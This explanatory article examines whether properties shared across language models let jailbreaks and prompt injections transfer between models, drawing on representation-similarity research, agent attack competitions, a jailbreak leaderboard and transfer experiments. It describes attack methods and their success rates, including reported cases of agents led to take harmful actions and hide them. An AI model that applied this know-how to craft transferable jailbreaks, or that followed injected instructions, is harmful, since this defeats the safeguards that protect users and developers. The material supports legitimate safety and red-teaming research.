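# Dual-use risks of research on properties shared across AI models

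## What are shared properties of AI models, and why might knowing them be dangerous?

A shared property of AI models is a regularity that appears in several models even though different developers trained them separately. For instance, two language models from rival companies may encode the same sentence in similar ways, or may depend on a similar internal signal when they refuse a harmful request. Safety researchers look for such regularities because a tool based on one could work on many models, but the same knowledge might help an attacker build a single attack that works on many models. This makes the search for shared properties dual-use research, meaning research done for a good purpose that could also do harm. Its findings may also be information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information.

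### Models and their protections

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model passes the input through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, which is the model's representation of the input at that layer. Each representation is a point in a space of many dimensions, where texts of similar meaning tend to lie close together. Some directions in the space correspond to recognisable concepts, such as whether a request is harmful, and a small classifier called a probe can detect these concepts from the representation.

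Developers add safety training because learning to predict text does not by itself teach a model to refuse anything. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports that this training mainly changes the components that control how a response begins and its style, and leaves core knowledge largely unchanged. If that is right, a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still contain the explanation. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

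Many companies also use external safeguards, which are separate filters or classifiers that check a model's inputs, outputs or internal signals. A company that runs a model on its own servers can require these safeguards and update them without retraining the model. But anyone can download, inspect and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so users can run it without any safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

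Open-weight models also give attackers somewhere to practise. An attacker can develop a jailbreak on a model whose internals are visible (the source model) and then try it on a commercial one whose internals are hidden (the target model). An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was made for. How often this happens is an empirical question, but the reason to expect it at all comes from research that had little to do with security.

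### Where the idea came from

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI described image-recognition networks in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network detects, such as a curved edge. A circuit is a set of features whose connections perform a small computation, such as detecting a car from its wheels and windows. The researchers also proposed what became known as the universality hypothesis: "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, had appeared in several networks with different designs.

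The universality hypothesis says that different models learn similar features and circuits. According to "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits", if the hypothesis holds in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of visual features and use it on any model. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a few models of particular importance to society, study each from scratch, and hope that those models stop changing every year.

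In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued more broadly that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks differ in design or one learns from text and another from images. They reasoned that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, that larger networks are more likely to find the best of these, and that deep networks tend towards simple solutions. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on the widest range of tasks also had the most similar representations.

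The resemblance between language and vision models was much weaker. For each item in a collection, Huh and colleagues listed the items that each model placed nearest to it and measured how much the lists overlapped. The best score was 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. They left open whether this indicated real agreement or large differences still to be explained.

### How well it has held up

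Several groups have since re-examined this evidence, and support for the broad form of the hypothesis has weakened. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common, because chance similarity increases with size. They estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the pairing of inputs between models and recomputing the scores. Once they corrected for this, the trend towards one overall geometry largely disappeared, but the models still matched in which inputs they represented as neighbours.

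*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that even this agreement is coarse when one model handles text and the other images. Both models separate dogs from cars, for example, but they arrange the dogs differently. The overlap between the models' neighbour lists was 0.135 in a collection of 1,024 items, but fell to 0.008 in a collection of 15 million, where each item has much closer neighbours.

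The relevant comparison for jailbreaks is between language models, and the results there are much stronger. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from different families descriptions of images and compared how each model arranged the items within a single category. The correlations between models ranged from 0.94 to 0.98.

However, models with similar encodings can still behave differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to language models from eight families. Average similarity between models was 0.875 out of 1 in the earlier layers, before a probe could tell whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the later layers. Untrained networks, with random parameters, were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so some of the similarity comes from the common design of language models rather than from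 training. Usama and Chang used one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated by size, which is a reason to trust the gap between early and late layers more than the exact figures.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves convergence under narrow, idealised conditions for models that learn by matching two separate observations of one scene, such as two photographs or two captions. Two such models end up with the same representation, apart from a rotation, even if one sees only photographs and the other only captions. Language models instead learn to match the beginning of a document to its continuation, which shares its wording and style as well as its subject. They therefore use some of their capacity on wording and style, which do not carry over to images. Balestriero and LeCun think this is probably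 why the representations of language models only partly match those of vision models.

A further difficulty is deciding what counts as "the same". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the field has no settled principles for when a finding about one model's internals should hold for another. Two mechanisms may match in

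- what they do,
- where they sit in the network,
- when they appear during training,
- how they connect to other components, or
- what geometric form they take.

Trott tracked one simple component, which looks back at the preceding token, in four sizes of a small language model, each trained nine times. The component appeared at nearly the same stage of training every time, but its position in the model varied. In an introduction for newcomers, Strad describes a related result in which networks of different designs, trained on problems from one branch of mathematics, arrived at the same general algorithm but built it from different parts. An attack might carry over between such models if it relied on a component's function, but would probably fail if it relied on the component's exact location.

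The tools for finding shared features can also mislead. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that a standard tool, tested on two models of different design, labelled many features as shared even though the corresponding directions in the two models were almost unrelated.

Evidence so far suggests that language models from different developers encode inputs in similar ways, but the evidence is much weaker that they get from input to answer in similar ways. Refusal happens somewhere between input and answer, so researchers have to study it directly and cannot rely on general similarity scores to determine whether it works the same way in different models.

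### What safety researchers want from it

The practical motive for studying shared properties is to avoid repeating work. Researchers usually build inspection tools for one model at a time, and much of that work is lost when the developer releases a successor. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a representation into a dictionary of features that people or other models can label. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four small language models from four families. It captured 96.6% of what separate dictionaries captured, and they could attach a new model to it without changing the existing labels.

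Probes also seem to transfer between models, with exceptions. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), monitoring probes built on one model kept on average at least 85% of their above-chance performance on another. Some failed even where the second model's representations clearly contained the information the probe was built to detect. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tested 30 pairs of models and found that a closer fit between two models' representations did not guarantee better probe performance. A company that moved a safety monitor to a new model would still have to test it there.

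*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) went beyond reading representations by transferring several tools across 110 pairs of models, including a direction that influences whether a model refuses. The results varied considerably with the method used to match the two models. A defender could use such a direction to check or strengthen refusals in a new model, but someone with access to an open-weight model's parameters could use it to weaken them. A paper probably could not report one use and withhold the other, because both depend on the same direction.

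### Two meanings of "universal"

Discussions of this risk often confuse two meanings of "universal". Olah and colleagues call a feature universal if it forms reliably in different models. Security researchers call a jailbreak universal if it works for many different harmful requests, even if it works on only one model. If a universal jailbreak unlocks every forbidden subject on one company's model but does not transfer to other models, that company can deal with it alone. A jailbreak can also transfer without being universal, for example by drawing a single harmful answer from ten companies' models. The most serious case would be a universal jailbreak that also transferred widely.

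### From a finding to an attack

Publications about shared properties also differ in how much they help an attacker. The least specific describe a general regularity, such as that language models from different families represent the same sentences as similar, which is not enough to attack anything. An explanation of how a weakness works is more useful. It might identify what a refusal depends on inside a model and why certain inputs fail to trigger it. An attacker would still have to design an attack, and a defender needs much the same explanation to fix the weakness. The most useful to an attacker is a working attack, which is an input or a piece of software that someone can run without understanding it.

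Knowledge of a shared property probably also stays useful longer than knowledge of a particular attack. A developer can often block an attack with a new filter, but a regularity that comes from the way everybody trains language models will last until that training changes.

That persistence is one difference between a shared weakness and an ordinary software flaw. People who find an ordinary flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means first telling those who can fix it and then informing the public after an agreed delay, known as an embargo. This works best when one company owns the product and can repair it. When many models share a weakness, their various owners may not be equally able or willing to act, and nobody may be able to fix the copies of open-weight models already in circulation.

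The worry about publishing such findings can be set out as a chain:

1. Researchers publish a finding about a shared property.
2. An attacker turns the finding into a working attack.
3. The attack transfers to other models.
4. The safeguards around those models fail to stop it.

Harm requires every link to hold, and each can be tested. Publication matters only if attackers did not already know the finding and would not soon have discovered it themselves. Evaluators can partly check this by reviewing what was already public. To test the second link, they could give the finding to one team of testers, withhold it from another, and compare the attacks each team produces. They can test transfer by running an attack on target models and counting successes. They can test the last link by repeating that trial with external safeguards switched on, because an attack that works on a model without them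 may fail against the product people use.

If the last three links each held half the time, independently, one published finding in eight would lead to a successful attack. But attackers can try again after a failure, and one success might affect many systems, so a low probability for any single finding would be only mildly reassuring.

Research on text embeddings offers an early example of a regularity across models being turned into a working attack, though the attack concerns privacy and not jailbreaks. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text, and companies store large numbers of embeddings in databases for search. A year after Huh and colleagues published their hypothesis, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used a stronger version of it to translate embeddings from an unknown model into the space of a known one,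 without needing examples of the same text embedded by both. They wanted to expose the problem, and warned that someone who obtained only the stored embeddings could infer sensitive facts about the original documents. They also released their software.

Jha and colleagues trained translators on search questions and encyclopedia text, then applied them to medical records. The share of embeddings that landed closest to their true counterpart ranged from 1% for one pair of models to 100% for another. Their scenario also begins with a database that has already leaked, so the experiment did not test whether the database's protections hold.

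## Do attacks found on one model work on others?

Most attacks transferred between models in some experiments, and almost none did in others. In the larger and more recent tests, attacks that worked on a well-defended model usually also worked on models with weaker defenses, but attacks found on weakly defended models seldom worked on well-defended ones.

### Image classifiers

Researchers first measured transfer in image classifiers, networks that assign a label such as "bus" to a picture. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2014), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that a change too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other classifiers, including some trained on a separate set of pictures. The attacker still had to compute a new change for each picture.

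Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues removed that requirement in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). For each of six classifiers, they computed a single faint pattern that changed the label of most photographs they added it to. They then tried each pattern on the other five classifiers. The pattern made for one classifier, VGG-19, changed the label of more than half the photographs on every other classifier. But all six had learned the same task from the same public collection of photographs, so the result did not show that attacks would carry over between products that companies train separately on their own data.

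### Automated attacks on language models

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used an automated search on open-weight models to find strings of text that made the models comply when added to a harmful request. They then tried the same strings on commercial chatbots, counting a request as a success if any of several strings worked. The success rate was 87% on GPT-3.5, 66% on PaLM-2, 48% on Claude 1, 47% on GPT-4 and 2% on Claude 2. The two Claude results show that transfer can differ greatly between successive models from one company.

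A later paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), tested such strings more widely, on 13 open-weight models, and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent. Much depended on how the developer had taught a model to refuse. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were very hard to jailbreak, even with strings made on those same models, while models trained only to imitate good answers were easy to jailbreak. The two papers' results are compatible, because a few targets can be very vulnerable to the best of several strings even when transfer between most pairs of models is poor.

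Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues reported an even clearer failure of attacks to transfer in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). Using more than 40 open-weight models that accept pictures and text, they computed pictures that would make a model answer harmful requests. The pictures worked on the models they were made for and on almost no others, even when the source and target models shared a vision component or a language model. Transfer partly succeeded only between nearly identical models, such as two versions of one model from different stages of training. An attacker could make transfer to a particular target more likely by computing the picture on a group of very similar models, but few attackers could obtain such a group for a commercial model.

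All three papers used automated searches that relied on the source model's internals. People usually write jailbreaks in ordinary language, and those attacks might transfer differently.

### Public competitions

The largest body of evidence on attacks written by people comes from competitions to attack AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to do things such as send email or buy goods. Most of the attacks are prompt injections, text that leads an agent to break its operator's rules. An injection is indirect if the attacker hides it in something the agent reads, such as a web page. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

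In a competition, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models from eight developers, in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%, got an agent to break its rules. Competitors repeatedly got every model to produce every behaviour the organisers had set as a target.

The organisers then tested attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Attacks found on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 transferred best, and o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were among the easiest targets. Models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses. The organisers interpreted the high rate of transfer as a sign of shared vulnerabilities, which could cause many systems to fail together. They may be right, but transfer to a weak target is poor evidence of shared vulnerabilities, since a badly defended model may be vulnerable to almost any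 competent attack.

Most successful attacks were closely tailored to one model and one task. A smaller group worked much more broadly with only minor changes. One short template worked for 58% of the target behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on models from Cohere and Meta.

The organisers also selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks made models break their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. The attacks also worked well on the two models from outside the competition. The attacks were hand-picked, and with ten attempts only one had to succeed, so these figures are well above what a typical attack would achieve.

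More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on ability tests, but its resistance to attack had not improved in proportion. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), UK AISI used the competition's data to compare models' robustness with their scores on difficult science questions. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). UK AISI concluded that safeguards' strength depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. A company therefore cannot count on its next model to resist old attacks just because it is more capable.

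A later competition measured the direction of transfer more precisely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models, with 8,648 successes. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and also concealed it, which was a stricter rule than in 2025. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on the most robust model to 8.5% on the least robust. Attacks that worked on the most robust models succeeded on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks found on vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones.

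This asymmetry probably limits what attackers gain by practising on open-weight models. If an open-weight model is less robust than the commercial target, most attacks found on it will fail on the target. The best model for developing attacks would be the most robust one attackers can access, which is likely to be a commercial product whose owner can watch for attacks.

Gray Swan now repeats the competition regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Attacks collected in earlier rounds can be tested on newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 1,810 attacks from the early 2026 rounds, tried on two models released later. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

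OpenAI reports a similar improvement for jailbreaks in *Path to Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can overstate the newer model's advantage. The system card explains that OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks came from automated attackers instructed to beat earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models are to be expected.

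Attackers may also be able to reuse the systems that generate attacks. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that a language model trained to attack one target also succeeded against targets not used in its training.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of recent commercial models. It reports tests carried out in June and July 2026 for FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley. The researchers gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into complete attacks. They drew 1,000 attacks at random from more than 100 million possible combinations, and one experienced tester put together another 500 by hand, without tailoring them to any particular model. All the models faced the same 1,500 attacks, so the results show how far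 a fixed set of attacks works across developers.

The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, Timm and colleagues tested the variants in three rounds for each pairing of model and domain. A variant had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72. A variant that passed all three rounds in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak for that model.

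| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated at over $14,000 |

Many of the expert-built variants transferred between models from two competing companies. Of the 500, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) were on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These add up to 616, so at least 116 variants must have been universal jailbreaks on both models, though not necessarily in the same domain. None of the 500 reached the threshold on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. These four models may still have given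 some harmful answers, because a variant that worked on half of a domain's requests would not have counted.

Protection also differed by domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Ten of the expert-built variants were universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In every other domain, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. An attack that transfers to a model in one domain may therefore fail on the same model in another.

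Timm and colleagues also compared the success rates of variants with and without each technique. On Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, some techniques raised the success rate consistently across both models and all five domains, while others helped only in some combinations of model and domain. The random and expert-built variants nevertheless exposed much the same weak points. Ranking the ten combinations by success rate gave nearly the same order for both kinds of variant (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be identical).

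Timm and colleagues rarely copied a public jailbreak word for word. They expected exact copies to do poorly because companies patch widely circulated prompts, so they usually wrote a new prompt based on the same idea, which could look different enough to get past the patch. In their words, "What transfers is the underlying mechanism, adapted to a fresh construction." They designed the test on this premise and did not report comparing the original prompts with adapted ones. Their results are at least consistent with it, since techniques drawn largely from public sources produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two current models. If the premise is correct, patching a published prompt fixes only part of the weakness, and describing how a prompt works reveals part of the attack even if the prompt itself is withheld.

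The table's costs for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the total spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives only $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. For the two models for which the search found none, $14,000 is a statistical lower bound on what an attacker using this method would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

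Timm and colleagues also separately estimated what an attacker would spend to find and confirm a first universal jailbreak, allowing for many variants being near-duplicates. Excluding biology, the estimate was $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing the assumptions changed the dollar amounts but not the ranking of the models. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual costs.

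Two features of the test probably made the models look safer than they are. The automated judges missed about 24% of the responses that human reviewers considered real jailbreaks, while wrongly flagging about 2% of the others. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which can be especially effective against well-defended models. However, they did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the counts do not measure how much the answers would help an attacker.

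The test also cannot separate a model's own resistance from the effect of external safeguards. Timm and colleagues accessed all the models through the companies' commercial services, with whatever filters the companies had in place. They attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. The leaderboard therefore combined two steps in the chain from publication to harm, transfer and the final safeguards.

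A different leaderboard had similar results at the top and bottom. In August 2026, the security company F5 ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last (F5, 2026).

Someone who only wants dangerous information may need only the model with the weakest safeguards among those able to provide it. If one model refuses, they can try another, so they don't need an attack that works on all of them. Transfer matters more to an attacker who wants something from a particular product, such as access to the most capable model or control of an agent that a company has deployed.

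### Attacks made for a single system

A model that resists a set of existing attacks may still be vulnerable to one made for it. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with software in which one model attacks another, and reported that some attacks still got past the models' defences.

By the end of 2025, UK AISI's testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested, though the time they needed was rising for at least some products. UK AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. This difference fits the uneven transfer that FAR.AI later measured.

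The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI reported in the model's system card, published on 9 July 2026, that UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch. Some took only hours to find, although the testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning partial inside knowledge of the system.

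FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July and found no universal jailbreaks. This is compatible with UK AISI's result because UK AISI's experts had privileged access and developed attacks for this system, whereas FAR.AI tried a fixed set of attacks through the public service. FAR.AI also deliberately left out an automated method, introduced by UK AISI in February 2026, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's result is therefore good evidence that well-known techniques transfer poorly to GPT-5.6 Sol, but weak evidence that the model has no universal jailbreak.

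UK AISI's figures describe one system at a time, so they do not show whether a jailbreak made for GPT-5.6 would work on another company's model. The agent competitions suggest that it might well work on less robust models, but that would add little danger, since an attacker can already break some of those for a few hundred dollars. Transfer between well-defended models would matter much more, because attackers could then break systems that resist known techniques.

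## Why do some attacks transfer and others fail to?

A text jailbreak is more likely to transfer if it works reliably on the source model and if the source and target models represent text in similar ways. An attack that directly changes a model's internal numbers usually fails on other models, because separately trained models can hold much the same information in different coordinates. The evidence for both comes from open-weight models tested without external safeguards, most of them far smaller than current commercial models.

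### Attack strength and model similarity

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) looked for measurements that would predict transfer. They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 attacks. They then collected ten responses to each attack from every model, about two million responses.

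An earlier version of the paper, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), defines strength and success exactly. A separate language model scored each response from 0, for a safe or irrelevant answer, to 1, for a fully helpful answer to the harmful request. An attack's strength on a model is the mean of its ten scores, and its success is the highest of the ten. An attack that scores 0.8 once and 0 nine times has a strength of 0.08 and a success of 0.8. The researchers measured strength on the source model and success on the target model, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs the attack to work on the target only once.

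Whether an attack appears to work can depend heavily on how many responses a researcher collects. For nearly one attack in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1, so a researcher who collected a single response could have recorded either a complete failure or a complete success. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that even ten responses were far too few. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, ten attempts will miss it 99% of the time.

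To measure how similar two models are, the researchers used a version of Huh and colleagues' comparison of nearest neighbours:

1. They gave both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each prompt's representation about four-fifths of the way through the model's layers.
2. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts whose representations were nearest to it, once for each model.
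3. They divided the number of neighbours that appeared on both lists by the number of different neighbours on the two lists together, adding up the counts over all the prompts.

Suppose two lists of 100 neighbours share 60. Together they contain 100 + 100 − 60 = 140 different prompts, so the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43. Two lists drawn at random from 10,000 prompts would share about one neighbour and score about 0.005, so chance contributes little to the scores. The researchers chose harmless prompts because two models might have looked similar on harmful ones simply by having learned to refuse the same requests.

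They then asked how well an attack's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target). Their prediction score is the probability that an attack that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than an attack that failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. They averaged the scores for the two directions of transfer, because similarity between models has no direction.

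No pair of highly similar models had a low prediction score, but some dissimilar pairs also had high scores, and Angell described the overall correlation as loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which might mean that the relationship strengthens as models grow. However, only six of the 20 models were that large, so the tighter correlation is based on just 15 pairs, and three of the six were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

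The prediction score measures how well someone could pick out the attacks that will transfer, but gives little indication of how many will. If a target resisted all but ten attacks, the score could still be close to 1, provided those ten were among the strongest on the source. Attacks may therefore rank in a similar order of strength on similar models, even if one model is much harder to break.

Jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character or appeal to its helpfulness transferred far more often than jailbreaks that disguise the request in a cipher. Angell and colleagues think that attacks in natural language exploit what models have in common, while ciphers depend on quirks of a particular model. Part of the gap may arise simply because some targets can't decode the cipher. Angell noted in the talk that models often misread a disguised request and give a useless answer. Small models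 probably do this more often than large ones, so the gap might be narrower among today's most capable models.

### Does similarity cause transfer?

Models from one family tend to be similar, but they may also have learned from the same data or from each other's outputs. Any of these could make them vulnerable to the same attacks, and Angell accepted that measured similarity might only be a proxy for the real cause. To test whether similarity itself causes transfer, the researchers changed the similarity between two models and checked whether transfer changed too.

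The researchers chose three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. Similarity rose in all three pairs. The largest rise was from 0.28 to 0.42, which is equivalent to two models agreeing on about 59 of 100 neighbours, up from about 44. In all three pairs, attacks that were strong on the imitating model then transferred better to the model it had imitated. This was true of both the original attacks and new ones that the researchers computed on the imitating model. The improvement was slight in the pairs of small models and larger in the pair with 14 and 27 billion parameters.

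This is better evidence than a correlation, but imitation changes more than the arrangement of a model's representations. It can also change the model's tone, the format of its answers and perhaps which requests it treats as acceptable, and any of these might affect transfer. Transfer also did not closely follow similarity during training, where similarity jumped early and then levelled off. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas a jailbreak depends on the whole model. One published version of their abstract says that greater similarity "causally increases transfer", while another says that it does so "systematically", a weaker claim that fits the evidence better.

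An audience member at Angell's talk raised a more basic objection. A model should represent harmless prompts in almost the same way just before and just after refusal training, yet it will respond to harmful requests very differently. Angell agreed that such counterexamples are possible, but replied that harmless prompts are a harder test, so finding any correlation with them is more impressive. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but similarity on harmless prompts still cannot be enough for an attack to transfer. The target's safety training must matter too, which would help explain why the strings of Zou and colleagues worked so much better on Claude 1 than on its successor.

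Imitation can also pass on resistance. In one pair, Qwen 2.5 7B was trained to imitate Llama 3.1 8B. Before training, a well-known role-play jailbreak had a strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen but was weak on Llama. After training, Qwen began to refuse it. Angell presented this as an interesting example, not a general result, because it concerns one jailbreak on which the two models had differed unusually widely. The training data also included some refusals, which may have contributed. If the effect is real, a company that trains its model on a competitor's answers could acquire some of the competitor's defences as well as some of its weaknesses, even if the training data contained no harmful exchanges.

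### Attacks on internal representations

Similarity between models helps only some kinds of attacks to transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (Gupta et al., 2025) tries to explain why text jailbreaks often transfer between language models, while the image jailbreaks of Schaeffer and colleagues almost never did. It proposes that attacks on a model's input, such as a changed sentence, can transfer readily, while attacks on its representations, which directly alter the numbers inside the model, transfer only if the two models' internal geometries line up.

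They derived this from a very simple model, which turns an input x into a single score:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The score might stand for how strongly the model tends to comply with a request. The representation φ(x) is a list of H numbers, and w is a list of H weights. To compute w · φ(x), the model multiplies each number by the matching weight and adds up the results.

Rotating all of the first model's representations and weights in the same way produces a second model. The two models have different internal numbers, but they give every input the same score, because rotating two lists of numbers together leaves their dot product unchanged.

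An example with H = 2 shows what happens to an attack. Suppose the first model represents an input as (3, 4) and has weights (2, 1), so its score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. A quarter turn changes the representation to (−4, 3) and the weights to (−1, 2), but the score is still (−1) × (−4) + 2 × 3 = 10.

- **Input attack.** An attacker rewords the input so that the first model represents it as (5, 5), which raises the score to 15. The second model represents the reworded input as (−5, 5), and its score is also 5 + 10 = 15. The attack transfers completely.
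- **Representation attack.** An attacker adds (2, 1) directly to the first model's representation, which again gives (5, 5) and a score of 15. Adding (2, 1) to the second model's representation gives (−2, 4), and its score is 2 + 8 = 10. The attack has no effect at all.

The general result follows in the same way. For an addition of a fixed length ε, the most effective direction is that of the weights w, and it raises the first model's score by ε|w|, where |w| is the length of w. The second model's weights have the same length but lie at some angle θ to w, so the same addition changes its score by ε|w| cos θ. Dividing the second change by the first gives the transfer ratio, the fraction of the attack's effect that survives:

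R = cos θ

The ratio is 1 if the weights of the two models point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If it is negative, the attack pushes the second model towards refusal.

If the rotation is random, R behaves like one coordinate of a randomly chosen arrow of length 1 in a space of H dimensions. The squares of the arrow's H coordinates must add up to 1, so each square averages 1/H, and a typical coordinate is about as large as 1/√H. More exactly, the average size of R, ignoring its sign, is

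E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

For H = 4,096, a common width for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is about 0.012. The second model's score would move on average only 1.2% as much as the first's, and half the time in the wrong direction. Gupta and colleagues proved a bound that implies the chance of the second score moving even a tenth as much as the first, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

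Real models are not rotated copies of each other, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. They start from different random parameters, see data in a different order and compute somewhat different functions. The derivation shows that an attack on representations may fail to transfer even between models that behave identically. Experiments are needed to determine whether the internal directions of real models are as unrelated as those produced by a random rotation.

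### Tests on real models

Gupta and colleagues ran those experiments on image classifiers, language models and vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text.

| Models | What the attack changed | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | The picture | Similar to the source model, or slightly lower |
| Image classifiers of the same design | Representations at an internal layer | Ineffective |
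| Eight language models from several developers | Representations of the input | Almost none |
| Thirteen versions of one language model | Representations of the input | Consistently high |
| Vision-language models | The text | Every attack transferred, to varying degrees |

Whether an attack on a language model's representations worked, even on its source model, depended strongly on the random starting point. Gupta and colleagues say that this limits their conclusions about language models. Comparing the third and fourth rows is still informative, because the method was the same and only the relationship between the models changed. The thirteen versions all came from one Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained further on three datasets.

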